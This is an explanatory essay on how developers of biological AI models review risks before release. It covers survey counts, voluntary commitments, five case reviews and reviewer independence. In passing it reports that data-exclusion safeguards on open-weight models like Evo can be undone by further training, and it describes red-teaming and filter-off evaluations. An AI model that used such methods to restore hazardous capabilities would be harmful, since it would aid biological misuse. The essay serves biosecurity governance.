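# Independence and common standards in developers' risk reviews of biological AI models

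## Biological AI models and the risk reviews their developers run

A biological AI model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, instead of ordinary text. Scientists use these models to predict the shape of a protein, judge whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, and design molecules that do not exist in nature. Some of the same abilities could help someone do harm, so much of the work is dual-use research, meaning research done for good ends whose results could also serve bad ones. Developers therefore sometimes review a model's risks before they release it. This is a self-review even when the developer invites outsiders to advise, because the developer decides whether to hold the review, whom to ask, and what to do with the findings.

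### What the models do and who builds them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The order of the letters largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in a cell. DNA can be written the same way with only four letters. Developers of genome models borrowed a training method from text models. They take a huge collection of natural sequences, hide some of the letters (typically 15–20%) and train the model to fill the gaps. Many protein models are trained in much the same way. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the European Commission's research service, describes each level of biology as having its own vocabulary and grammar. A model that fills gaps well has learned much of that grammar without anyone labelling the sequences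 by hand.

Biological AI models differ in what they produce. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Other models score mutations, and a growing number write new sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes some of the more striking cases. Researchers used ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, to make a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. The Arc Institute, a research institute in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and sixteen of these worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues add that no published study has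 yet experimentally validated an AI design for a new human pathogen, though they think the barriers are falling.

Biological AI models differ from frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose text models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also distinguishes general-purpose systems from specialised biological tools. The distinction matters here because the two kinds of model tend to come from different kinds of organisation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found in a 2026 survey that most of the biology models with a public record come from universities, followed by research institutes and then companies. Companies are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable. Drug companies also build models in-house, but outsiders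 know little about those. Most biological models are small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even the largest training runs in biology use about a hundredth of the computing power of a frontier run. A university group can afford to build a typical biological model, but it is much less likely than a frontier company to employ people to assess misuse.

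Open release is customary in this field, but what developers release varies. In Epoch AI's survey, 58% of models came with public code for running them, 46% with their training data and 28% with their training code. Only 23% came with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the learned parameters, run the model and alter it. Ruiz Serra and colleagues likewise found that developers disclosed neither weights nor training code for nearly half of the 480 models studied. Much of what stays private is not shared in any form, and only 3.8% of models in Epoch AI's survey were available solely through a programming interface, where a developer can see and limit use.

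Protein designers have practical reasons to share their models openly. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of laboratories that develops protein-modelling software, told the US standards agency that sharing code, weights and data had sped up the field and brought its tools to researchers in many more disciplines. Developers also build on one another's work. Of the 1,196 models Epoch AI lists, 253 are adaptations of an earlier model, and 58 of those start from the ESM-2 family. Openness also helps somewhat with safety, because outsiders can test a model they can download. But developers cannot take back published weights, so any risk assessment they intend to do has to happen before release.

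### Risk assessment, evaluation and safeguard

A risk assessment is a documented judgement, made before a model's release, of how the model could contribute to harm. For example, a laboratory has made one if it asks two biosecurity specialists to consider who might misuse its model and how, and writes down their conclusions before deciding whether to release it.

An evaluation tests whether a model can perform a task that matters for risk. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, ran one in April 2026 on a frontier language model. Its testers had access to the unreleased model for a week, with the developer's biological content filter switched off. The model scored above every human expert on tests of expert-level knowledge. This result describes an ability, and the risk assessment covers whether that ability makes release unwise.

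A safeguard is a measure meant to reduce harm. For example, the Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data. A developer can add a safeguard without testing anything, or test a model thoroughly and release it without one. Safeguards can also fail. Epoch AI points out that anyone with a model's weights can train it further on the excluded data and recover the missing ability.

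Some things that sound like a review fall outside all three definitions under the strict rules that Epoch AI's staff wrote for their survey. A statement that the benefits of release outweigh the risks is a justification, not an assessment. Ordinary accuracy benchmarks do not count as evaluations, and removing poor-quality sequences from the training data does not count as a safeguard. The terms are easy to confuse. In the same rules, Epoch AI's staff classed assessments and evaluations as types of safeguard, and they separated the three only when they reported the results.

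### A self-review from start to finish

No standard procedure exists, so this example combines practices that Epoch AI counts with those that protein designers recommend to one another. Suppose that a university group plans a model for designing proteins. The head of the group decides whether to hold a review at all. The law seldom requires one; Ruiz Serra and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act, for example, leaves models for scientific research largely outside its practical reach. The timing of a review matters because the easiest safeguard, leaving out hazardous data, is available only before training begins. If the group first thinks about misuse when the paper is nearly finished, it can still add a filter, offer managed access (giving the model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked) or withhold the weights.

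The group then decides what question the review should answer. Protein designers tend to ask how much risk the model would add, given the tools and protections that already exist. This is sensible, but if a comparable model is already public, one more looks harmless, and a series of developers can each reach that conclusion about a slightly better model.

The group then tests the model. It may rely on its own members, consult colleagues, or bring in biosecurity specialists of its own choosing. It picks a few tasks that stand in for a capability of concern, meaning one that could contribute to large-scale biological harm. For instance, it might check that the model performs poorly on the kinds of sequence left out of its training data. The testers have good reason to publish few details, because a detailed account of the harm a model can do could help someone misuse it.

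The same people who built the model then weigh the results against the value of releasing it. They rarely have a risk threshold, meaning a level fixed in advance at which a model must be reviewed, restricted or withheld. If they decide to go ahead, they post the model and describe the review in the accompanying paper, often in no more than a paragraph. A good description names the experts, the method and the findings. If it says only that the developers took safety seriously, readers can't tell whether the review involved months of careful work or a short conversation.

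### The commitments of 2024

Protein designers have tried to set expectations for one another. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety, and on 8 March 2024 the scientists involved published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, better known as the Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments. The Decoder, a news site, counted 131 signatories that month, and by April 2025 there were 186, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker and scientists from the Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale. GeekWire reported at the time that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signers, though two of them had joined by 2025. All signed as individuals, and UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* states that a signature does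 not imply endorsement by the signer's institution.

In the fifth of the ten commitments, which covers models, signatories promise to "continuously evaluate the capabilities of our protein design software" and to seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful risks. Testing before release appears only in the next sentence, in a list of ways a signatory "can" carry out the promise, and a general clause lets each signatory enact the commitments in whatever way suits them. Later accounts have overstated this commitment. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article, says the signatories committed to undertake evaluations before release. That reading has some basis, because the statement of principles above the commitments describes a duty to assess and mitigate risks before software is "widely shared", but the commitment itself is worded more loosely.

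The commitments' omissions are more important. They call for assessments based on the judgement of scientists with relevant expertise, but a developer's own staff would meet that description, and nobody is responsible for checking whether an evaluation took place. They specify no evaluation method, and the sixth commitment, to support better ways of evaluating software, suggests that good methods were still lacking. A developer should limit access where "meaningful and unresolved" risks remain, but the developer decides which risks are meaningful. A signatory that evaluates nothing faces no consequences. Signatories do promise to report concerning research practices, but the examples given are intent to cause harm and breaches of the law, and a missing evaluation would fit neither.

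In the third commitment, by contrast, the signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazardous sequences, which an outsider could check against a list of suppliers. The commitments differ because the signatories think a protein design can do no harm until someone physically makes it. They therefore treat DNA synthesis as the main checkpoint and start from openness everywhere else. They also warn against overstating risks as an excuse for limiting open science. Someone who shares that view could find the loose wording on models proportionate, but it leaves a large gap for anyone who doubts that synthesis screening will catch enough. In an early commentary, *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, the teaching company DeepLearning.AI judged the whole text long on principles and relatively short on concrete actions.

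### How many developers report a review

Epoch AI's survey gives the best available count of how often developers document any assessment, evaluation or safeguard for their biological AI models. Its staff searched three academic databases for papers from about September 2024 onward that introduced such models, and found roughly 34,000 candidates. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, and then the full texts. A second language model read each remaining paper and recorded what the authors reported about the model and any such measures, with supporting quotations. The resulting database covers 1,196 models. Researchers reviewed the 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry in which the software had found a safeguard.

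Of the 1,196 models, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, 2.3% had risk-related evaluations and 3.2% had a safeguard of any kind. Those shares are small, and they still flatter the field, because Epoch AI included frontier language models in the database. For the companies that make those, review before release is now routine. They account for 60% of the models with an assessment and 68% of those with an evaluation. Some arithmetic turns the percentages into approximate numbers of models:

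| Reported in the paper | Share of all 1,196 | Models, roughly | Frontier language models | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.5% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 2.3% | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 21 | 17 |

About 30 models had a documented risk assessment, and only about a dozen of those were not frontier language models. Epoch AI puts the share of all models outside the frontier group with any safeguard at 1.4%, and the equivalent share with a risk assessment is about 1%. The dozen overstates the number of biological AI models in the strict sense, because Epoch AI's categories include research assistants that run on a general language model. Epoch AI names two examples of good practice outside the frontier group, Evo 2 and Google's AI Co-Scientist, and the second is such an assistant.

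The survey is more likely to have missed reviews than to have counted ones that didn't exist. Epoch AI used software to screen the papers for 1,124 of the models, and its staff checked only the positive findings by hand. The survey would also probably miss a review that a developer described on a website but not in the paper. Epoch AI dropped about 165 candidate papers that it would have had to buy individually, and the effect of this on the result is unclear. Still, only very large errors would change the overall finding. For even one model in ten to have had a documented assessment, the software would have had to miss three out of every four.

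The survey also calls for some caution because it was commissioned by Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity and so has an interest in evidence that safety work is scarce. Epoch AI published its search terms and its full instructions to the software, so critics can see exactly how strict the definitions were and argue for looser ones, but it shares the entries on safeguards only on request. In an earlier count, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) similarly found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. They also worked at Epoch AI with Sentinel Bio's money, so their count is hardly independent confirmation.

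Many of the 1,196 models probably need no risk review, such as those that predict how well a drug dissolves. If developers reviewed the few worrying models and skipped the rest, 2.5% might be about right. Villalobos and Atanasov offer some support for this, since they found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. But Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools that found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely its developers released it. Epoch AI's survey cannot settle whether developers reviewed the right models, because it measured neither how dangerous each model is nor whether its safeguards work.

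A survey of papers cannot detect a review that nobody wrote up. Some developers who reported nothing may have thought carefully about misuse and seen no reason to mention it, but outsiders cannot distinguish them from developers who never considered it. Critics of self-review object first to this lack of disclosure. Developers often do not publish the methods, the findings or the names of the reviewers, so nobody else can judge the work. Critics also object that reviewers may have a conflict of interest, because ties to the developer through money, career, authorship or access could bias their judgement. They point out that developers share no risk threshold, so two teams acting in good faith could find the same capability of concern and make opposite decisions. They add that when a developer's review reaches the wrong answer, usually nobody else has the power to overrule it.

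## What published self-reviews disclose

The complaint about disclosure is easier to test than the other three, because anyone can read what developers have published and note what they left out. The test is lenient, because the published reviews are likely to be among the better ones. Developers who write up a review have probably taken more care over it than those who don't.

### What an outsider needs

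Disclosure is adequate when it gives a competent outsider enough to check the developer's conclusion. The outsider need not end up agreeing, or be able to repeat every test, but should be able to find the step at which they would have judged differently. For a conclusion like "this model is safe to release", that takes seven pieces of information:

- the harms that the developer considered
- the tests it ran
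- the results, including the unwelcome ones
- the reviewers' names and their ties to the developer
- any dissent among the reviewers
- the decision rule, meaning the finding that would have led the developer to hold the model back
- the person or body that made the decision

The decision rule, which sets out what findings would stop a release, is easy to overlook. If no finding would have stopped the release, outsiders learn very little from a favourable one. Dissent is useful to disclose because readers learn more from one reviewer's specific concern and the developer's answer than from a report that every reviewer was satisfied.

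No authority requires developers to publish all this, and the closest thing to a template covers less. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between ten and twenty examples of developers' statements and practices as a reference for others who are unsure how to write their own. It tags each model with the actions its developer took, such as consulting experts, filtering training data or evaluating the model for misuse. Publishing tests or results has a separate tag, which is sensible because a developer can evaluate a model and keep the findings private. But there are no tags for who the reviewers were, what ties they had, whether they disagreed, or who decided and by what rule, so a developer could earn every tag without disclosing who judged the model.

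### Five reviews compared with the list

EvolutionaryScale reviewed ESM3-open, the small, publicly downloadable version of its protein model. The Arc Institute described its safety work on Evo 2 in two announcements, *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) and *Evo 2*, which it posted when *Nature* published the model in 2026. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) sets out Google DeepMind's review of that model. The other two cases come from university groups that study viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* (Martin, Gitter and Anantharaman, 2025) introduced a model that treats a viral genome as a set of proteins. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* (Dejean, Ferrell and colleagues, 2026) introduced LV-3C and LV-5B, which read all the proteins of a virus as one long sequence.

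| | ESM3-open | Evo 2 (announcements) | AlphaFold 3 | Protein Set Transformer | LV-3C and LV-5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms considered | By category | By category | By category | By category | Writing new sequences only |
| Tests run | Described | Mentioned | Comparison with other tools, no details | None for risk | None for risk |
| Results | Figures | In words | Conclusion only | Counts of training data | None |
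| Reviewers' names and ties | Neither | One helper named, a co-author | Neither, some fields given | Neither, fields given | No reviewers mentioned |
| Dissent | Unanimous support | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Each view summarised | Not mentioned |
| Decision rule | Benefits outweigh risks | None | No "material uplift" in risk | Benefits outweigh risks | None, only a comparison with Evo |
| Who decided | Not stated | Not stated | Reviewing council named, decider not | Authors, by implication | Authors, by implication |

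EvolutionaryScale disclosed the most about its tests. It removed 10.6 million sequences from ESM3-open's training data because they resembled proteins from viruses or from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. It also removed 14% of the keywords users can enter to describe the protein they want. It then compared ESM3-open with an equivalent model trained on the unfiltered data and published scores for both.

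The company disclosed much less about the people involved. It gave outside experts access to the model and a detailed technical report, and it states that they unanimously thought the benefits of release greatly outweighed any risks. Where it describes this review, it calls them experts from the scientific community, without saying how many there were, what they specialised in or whether any had worked with the company. Unanimity would be stronger evidence from a large group of biosecurity specialists than from a few former colleagues. Nothing suggests that the reviewers were former colleagues, but readers can't rule it out. In its launch announcement, *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale had promised to communicate the risks of its research and to evaluate its models before deploying them. It did both for ESM3-open, but neither promise required it to identify the reviewers.

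In their account of AlphaFold 3, by contrast, Griffin and colleagues describe the review process at length but disclose very little of its content. An internal responsibility team worked with the AlphaFold team and outside experts on an ethics and safety assessment, which Google DeepMind's Responsibility & Safety Council then reviewed. The company also consulted more than 50 experts in fields ranging from DNA synthesis to national security. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the model brings no "material uplift" in risk over other readily available structure-prediction tools.

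Readers can check part of this reasoning. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of molecules and does not design new ones, as Griffin and colleagues point out. The Protein Data Bank, one of their points of comparison, already holds openly available structures from viruses and other pathogens. But they do not reproduce the assessment, name the other AI tools they compared, or say how much extra risk would count as material. The 50 experts were consulted over the whole development of AlphaFold, so it is unclear how many considered the finished AlphaFold 3, and Griffin and colleagues do not report what any of them advised. Shiying. H and ptnhean, using their own method, similarly credit AlphaFold 3's developers with evaluating the model for misuse, but not with publishing the tests or the results.

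It was hard to tell which of AlphaFold 3's restrictions were safeguards. Google DeepMind limited access to the model at launch but never explicitly gave biosecurity as the reason, according to *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. Griffin and colleagues do present one measure as a biosecurity trial, in which the company's server would block a small number of viral protein sequences, and they invited comments on how well this worked. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs (2026), the model's joint developers, have since made preventing misuse one of the two aims of a shared biosecurity programme.

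### Two research groups judge their own models

Martin and colleagues trained Protein Set Transformer on more than 100,000 viral genomes, which raised the question of whether it posed a risk. They concluded that the risk was low, especially the risk of human pandemics, and gave two main reasons.

Martin and colleagues argue first from the training data. Of its 103,589 genomes, only 0.2% (about 200) are from viruses that infect humans and only 1% (about 1,000) are from viruses that infect mammals, the most likely source of new human infections. The group infers that these viruses probably had little influence on what the model learned. Anyone can check the percentages, because the group published its list of training genomes. The inference is less certain, because a model can learn a good deal from a few hundred examples, particularly if they share features with the other examples, and the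 group cites no test of how the model handles human viruses. EvolutionaryScale's comparison for ESM3-open shows that such a test is feasible.

Their second reason is that Protein Set Transformer works at the level of proteins, so a user would find it hard to get from its output to a complete viral genome, let alone a functioning one. Readers can check how the model works in the published code. Martin and colleagues also discuss another group's report that its model could write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They note that nobody had investigated how closely these genomes resembled the training data, and conclude that they probably did not differ much from it. But the lack of a comparison is not evidence either way. Sixteen of the Arc Institute's 285 designs worked, which shows that AI can write functioning genomes of this simple kind. The main argument still holds, because Protein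 Set Transformer does not write genomes at all.

Martin and colleagues also consulted three experts in biological machine learning and data science before the release, and all three supported it. Two thought the model posed no greater threat than ESM-2, the older protein model it builds on. The third had no general concerns but acknowledged that unforeseen problems could arise. None of the other four developers reports reviewers' opinions in this much detail, though it took Martin and colleagues only a few sentences. They do not name the experts or describe their ties in that passage, and the fields they list do not include biosecurity.

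Dejean and colleagues address the risks of LV-3C and LV-5B in four sentences. They acknowledge that the training data include human pathogens, but argue that the models pose substantially lower risk than generative genome models such as Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. They designed their models to produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a protein for later analysis, not to write new sequences. They also point out that their models learned by the usual method of filling gaps in sequences, whereas Evo learned to write a sequence from beginning to end. They conclude that their models would be of limited use for generating working new proteins or genomes.

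The factual steps are easy to check because the group posted its code and its list of training genomes. The step from the training task to low risk is harder to accept. EvolutionaryScale also trained ESM3 to fill in hidden positions, and it presents ESM3 as a generative model that writes new proteins, so the training task alone doesn't show whether a model can generate anything useful. LV-3C and LV-5B may be unable to, since EvolutionaryScale built ESM3 to generate proteins and made its largest version more than a hundred times the size of either. But Dejean and colleagues report no test that would show whether the two models can.

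The comparison with Evo is also one-sided. Martin and colleagues note that Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Dejean and colleagues count Evo's ability to write sequences against it but don't count the narrower training data in its favor. They also consider only one kind of harm. Epoch AI describes models that predict a pathogen's properties as particularly relevant to biosecurity, and a model can make such predictions without writing new sequences.

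LV-3C and LV-5B may well be low-risk, but four sentences of reasoning aren't enough to establish it. Because the reasoning is so short, a reader can see exactly where it needs more evidence, which is much harder to do with the seven pages on AlphaFold 3.

### Reported safeguards and verified ones

A developer can report a safeguard by stating that it exists, but verifying it requires someone independent to test whether it works. Many developers who do more than report a safeguard only test it themselves, which can be informative but depends heavily on what the developer chooses to measure.

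EvolutionaryScale reported how filtering ESM3-open's training data affected its predictions about viral proteins. One test measured how well the model predicted the effects of mutations, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement with laboratory rankings. Filtering cut the score on viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, about the level of a crude method that uses no information about the protein family. The score on other proteins barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45, which suggests that the filter was effective and precise on this task. Filtering had less effect on predictions of viral protein structures, lowering the score only from 0.60 to 0.56, again out of a maximum of 1.

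EvolutionaryScale published both mutation and structure scores for ESM3, so readers can weigh them for themselves. It could have published only the mutation scores and claimed to have removed most of what the model knew about viruses, but the structure scores give little evidence that anything changed. All the tests it lists measure prediction, although the company promotes ESM3 mainly as a way to generate proteins.

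In February 2025 the Arc Institute stated that its scientists had excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, and had "ensured" that Evo 2 would not give productive answers about them. In 2026 it reported that the exclusions weakened the model's performance on human viruses. It added that in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model), the sequences Evo 2 generated for pathogenic viral proteins were "effectively random". The later account is more modest and more useful, but neither announcement includes figures, so readers cannot tell how much performance weakened. The institute also cautioned that safety would need further work as models became more capable. It named one person who helped with responsible release, Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford, and readers can see her tie to the work because she is also a co-author.

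Outside researchers have found that excluding data from training protects less than it first appeared to. A developer can describe its tests accurately and still be wrong about how much protection they demonstrate, so this finding doesn't mean that any developer misreported its work. But readers will make the same mistake as the developer unless someone else checks. The share of models with a safeguard known to work must therefore be even smaller than the tiny share that Epoch AI counted.

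### The case for secrecy

Developers have a serious reason not to publish their risk reviews in full. Details of how a model could contribute to harm are an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do damage. Testing a capability of concern requires attempting part of a dangerous task, or something close to it. Publishing the method could save an attacker time, and publishing the results could help them choose a model.

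Open weights strengthen this argument. A software vendor can usually repair a flaw that a security researcher finds before the details are published. A developer can't repair copies of weights that others have already downloaded, so any weakness it discloses remains exploitable by anyone with a copy. Extra detail might also help a thousand honest readers a little each but help a single malicious reader a lot. And a developer can't safely judge each detail on its own, because readers could combine it with what others have published.

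This is a good argument for withholding some of the seven items, most clearly the methods of dangerous tests. A test result showing that a model does badly at something harmful is usually safe to publish, and EvolutionaryScale published such results, but a result showing that it does well may not be. Developers can safely publish the general categories of harm they considered, as all five did to some extent, but not detailed scenarios.

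Publishing the other items would create almost no hazard. Nobody can build a weapon from a reviewer's name, a list of past grants, the fact that one reviewer in six objected, or the name of the approving committee. A decision rule could be sensitive if it described a dangerous task in detail, but a developer can state it in general terms, for instance by saying it would withhold any model that outperformed existing public tools on a particular group of tests.

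Fear of misuse explains few of the five reviews' gaps in the lower half of the table. EvolutionaryScale published its scores on viral proteins, which a cautious developer might have withheld, but omitted the number of reviewers, which nobody could misuse. Griffin and colleagues left out the results, where secrecy may have been justified, but they also left out who the experts were and whether any of them objected. Dejean and colleagues had no risk tests to conceal. The more likely explanation is that nobody asked for the information and scientific papers have limited space.

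Developers also have legitimate reasons, unrelated to the misuse of biology, to keep reviewers' names private. People may speak more frankly if they aren't named, which is one reason many journals keep their referees anonymous, and some reviewers may worry about harassment. A developer can reduce both problems without hiding everything about its reviewers. It can still state how many it consulted, what they specialise in, who paid them and whether any had worked with the team. Readers would have to take those statements on trust, but they would know far more than they do about the people who reviewed ESM3-open.

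Even when secrecy is justified, publishing reassuring results and withholding alarming ones makes the public record look reassuring whatever the actual risk is. A developer can reduce this problem by stating that it has withheld a result, the result's general category and who has seen it. Readers then know that something is missing and can ask someone about it.

Epoch AI published part of its survey but made the entries on safeguards available only on request, to researchers and others with a legitimate interest. Most of the individual facts come from public papers, so the hazard presumably lies in the compilation, which would also serve as a list of capable models without safeguards. Readers can still criticise the survey using what Epoch AI published. On a smaller scale, EvolutionaryScale offered the full list of terms behind its keyword filter only on request.

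A developer could handle a whole risk review this way. It would publish the reviewers' names and ties, any dissent, the decision rule, the decision-maker and a summary of the results, and share the test methods only with people who have a good reason to see them. But the developer would also decide which reasons are good, so it could turn away its most persistent critics. This is less of a problem for Epoch AI, which is not defending a model of its own. Epoch AI's announcement does not define a legitimate interest, so the developer could not borrow a definition from it. To earn outsiders' trust, the developer would have to publish its criteria for access and report how many requests it had refused.

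## What makes a reviewer independent

Critics of conflicts of interest usually want reviewers to be "independent", but the word covers several arrangements, and a reviewer can have one without the others. A reviewer may take no money from a developer and still hope to work with it next year. Another may accept the developer's fee but keep the right to publish whatever they find. Readers therefore learn more by asking about each kind of dependence separately than by checking whether a reviewer is called independent.

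### Five kinds of dependence

A developer that chooses its own reviewers can favour people it expects to agree with it. It may do this unintentionally, because most people seek advice from colleagues whose judgement they already respect. The developer gains further influence if it can reduce or withhold the reviewers' fee, or decline to renew their contract. It has much less of this influence if someone else pays them a fixed fee.

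Developers also control access to their models. One might let reviewers test an unfiltered model for a month, while another lets them read a technical report for an afternoon. A reviewer who has only read the report may be free to say anything but have little evidence to base a judgment on. If a developer can also edit the findings, or hold them back until after release, readers can't take an absence of criticism as approval.

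The remaining kind of dependence is on future benefits. A reviewer on good terms with a developer may get early access to its next model, co-authorship of its next paper or a job. This tie is the hardest to declare because nothing has happened yet and the reviewer may not be thinking about it.

A reviewer can be external without being fully independent. The experts who examined ESM3-open came from outside EvolutionaryScale, but the company gave them the model, and readers know their views only from the company's summary. A university's safety officer is an insider, yet may be quite independent of a particular laboratory if the head of that laboratory can neither dismiss nor promote them. Independence is also separate from expertise, since someone with no ties to any protein designer may not know what to test. A conflict of interest describes a person's situation and does not imply bad faith.

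A reviewer's independence matters more when readers have to take more on trust. Readers can weigh the scores that EvolutionaryScale published without knowing anything about its reviewers. But when a developer has good reason to keep a dangerous test secret, readers have only the reviewer's word for the result, so the reviewer's ties matter much more.

### The Evo models as a hard case

Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor, co-authored the papers on Evo and Evo 2, and the Arc Institute credits her with helping to release Evo 2 responsibly. In August 2024, between the two releases, she and two other Evo co-authors wrote *AI and biosecurity* with seven colleagues. That *Science* article called for mandatory, independent evaluation of the most advanced biological models. In 2025 she was one of six authors of *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, which tested whether the effect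 of Evo 2's data exclusions survives further training. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that the effect may not survive.

On most of the five counts, Hernandez-Boussard was not independent of Evo 2. She worked with the team, shared responsibility for its paper and gained some credit from the model's success. The Arc Institute's announcement doesn't state who chose her or whether anyone paid her. It describes her as helping to put safety measures in place and doesn't call her a reviewer. Being close to the team helps an adviser do that job. Her ties are a problem only if someone treats her involvement as an independent assessment of the model.

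Her later work suggests that the ties did not bias her judgement. *AI and biosecurity* reported that within weeks of Evo's release, other scientists had trained the published weights further on data from viruses that infect humans. The viruses came from a harmless family, but the episode showed how easily others could undo the developers' precaution. The 2025 test checked Evo 2 for the same weakness. She would be unlikely to have volunteered for either project if her main concern had been the models' reputation.

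This evidence is limited. The *Science* article proposed rules for a narrow class of models and said existing ones were not expected to pose substantial risks, so Evo's authors gave up little by supporting it. Each publication also came after the release of the model it discussed. Candour after a release doesn't show what Hernandez-Boussard advised before it, whether the team followed her advice, or whether someone with no stake in the paper would have pressed harder. A short published account of her advice would answer these questions far better than inferences from her ties.

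The *Science* article handled disclosure well, telling readers about each tie where it might affect how they read the argument. Right after quoting the Evo paper, it gives the initials of the three people who worked on both papers. Where it praises the Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments, it notes that two more of its authors, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, had signed them as supporters.

### Evidence from auditing and medicine

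A single case rarely shows whether a reviewer's ties to a developer distorted their judgement, because nobody sees the review they would have written without those ties. Comparing many reviewers can show this, but no such comparison appears to exist for biological AI models. The best evidence therefore comes from other fields and applies only by analogy.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence. The researchers ran a randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The trial randomly assigned about half of 473 such plants to a reformed system for two years.

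| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | A random fifth of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

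To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. Towards the end of the trial, they also did this at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to file such a false report. The plants they audited responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

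In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the reform had not simply brought in more honest auditors.

Gujarat's usual auditors were external and technically qualified, and they had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could be disqualified for filing inaccurate reports. These precautions were not enough, and plants still chose and paid their own auditors.

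The trial has important limits as a guide to model reviews. The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from better pay or repeat checks. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone, for example, would do little if a plant could still bribe an auditor whom nobody checked. A second team can also measure a plant's pollution a few days later, but nobody can measure the risk of a biological AI model so directly. And the usual fee in Gujarat was often too low to cover the cost of taking measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them, whereas nothing suggests that reviewers of AI models invent results. The trial shows that how qualified auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report, but it can't show how large the effect would be in biology.

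The evidence from medicine is more extensive but has a weaker design. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if 50 in every 100 other studies found this, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

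The usual checklists for spotting bias did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often than those of other studies. Sound tests in a model review likewise don't guarantee a sound summary, and if a developer publishes the summary without the scores, readers can't tell whether the two match.

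These studies were not assigned to sponsors at random, and companies may invest in products that are more likely to work, which would produce some of the same pattern without any bias. The pattern also varies across medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical research, counted 11 earlier studies in surgical fields, five of which found a link between sponsorship and positive outcomes.

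Company authorship, which is closer to the Evo case, shows a similar association. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among 409 company-sponsored trials, the results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of those with a company employee or affiliate among the authors and 78.8% of those without. Trials funded by industry alone also favoured the sponsor more often than those with mixed funding, so the difference may partly reflect funding rather than authorship.

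Hopes of future business may also affect a reviewer's independence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Why ties are common, including among critics

A strict ban on reviewers with ties would exclude many of the people most able to do the work. Hanke and colleagues point out that a good review draws on knowledge of AI, biosecurity and national security, and that very few people have all three. Anyone who understands a genome model in detail has probably built one or worked with someone who has. People with access to relevant intelligence often can't share it with a university or company.

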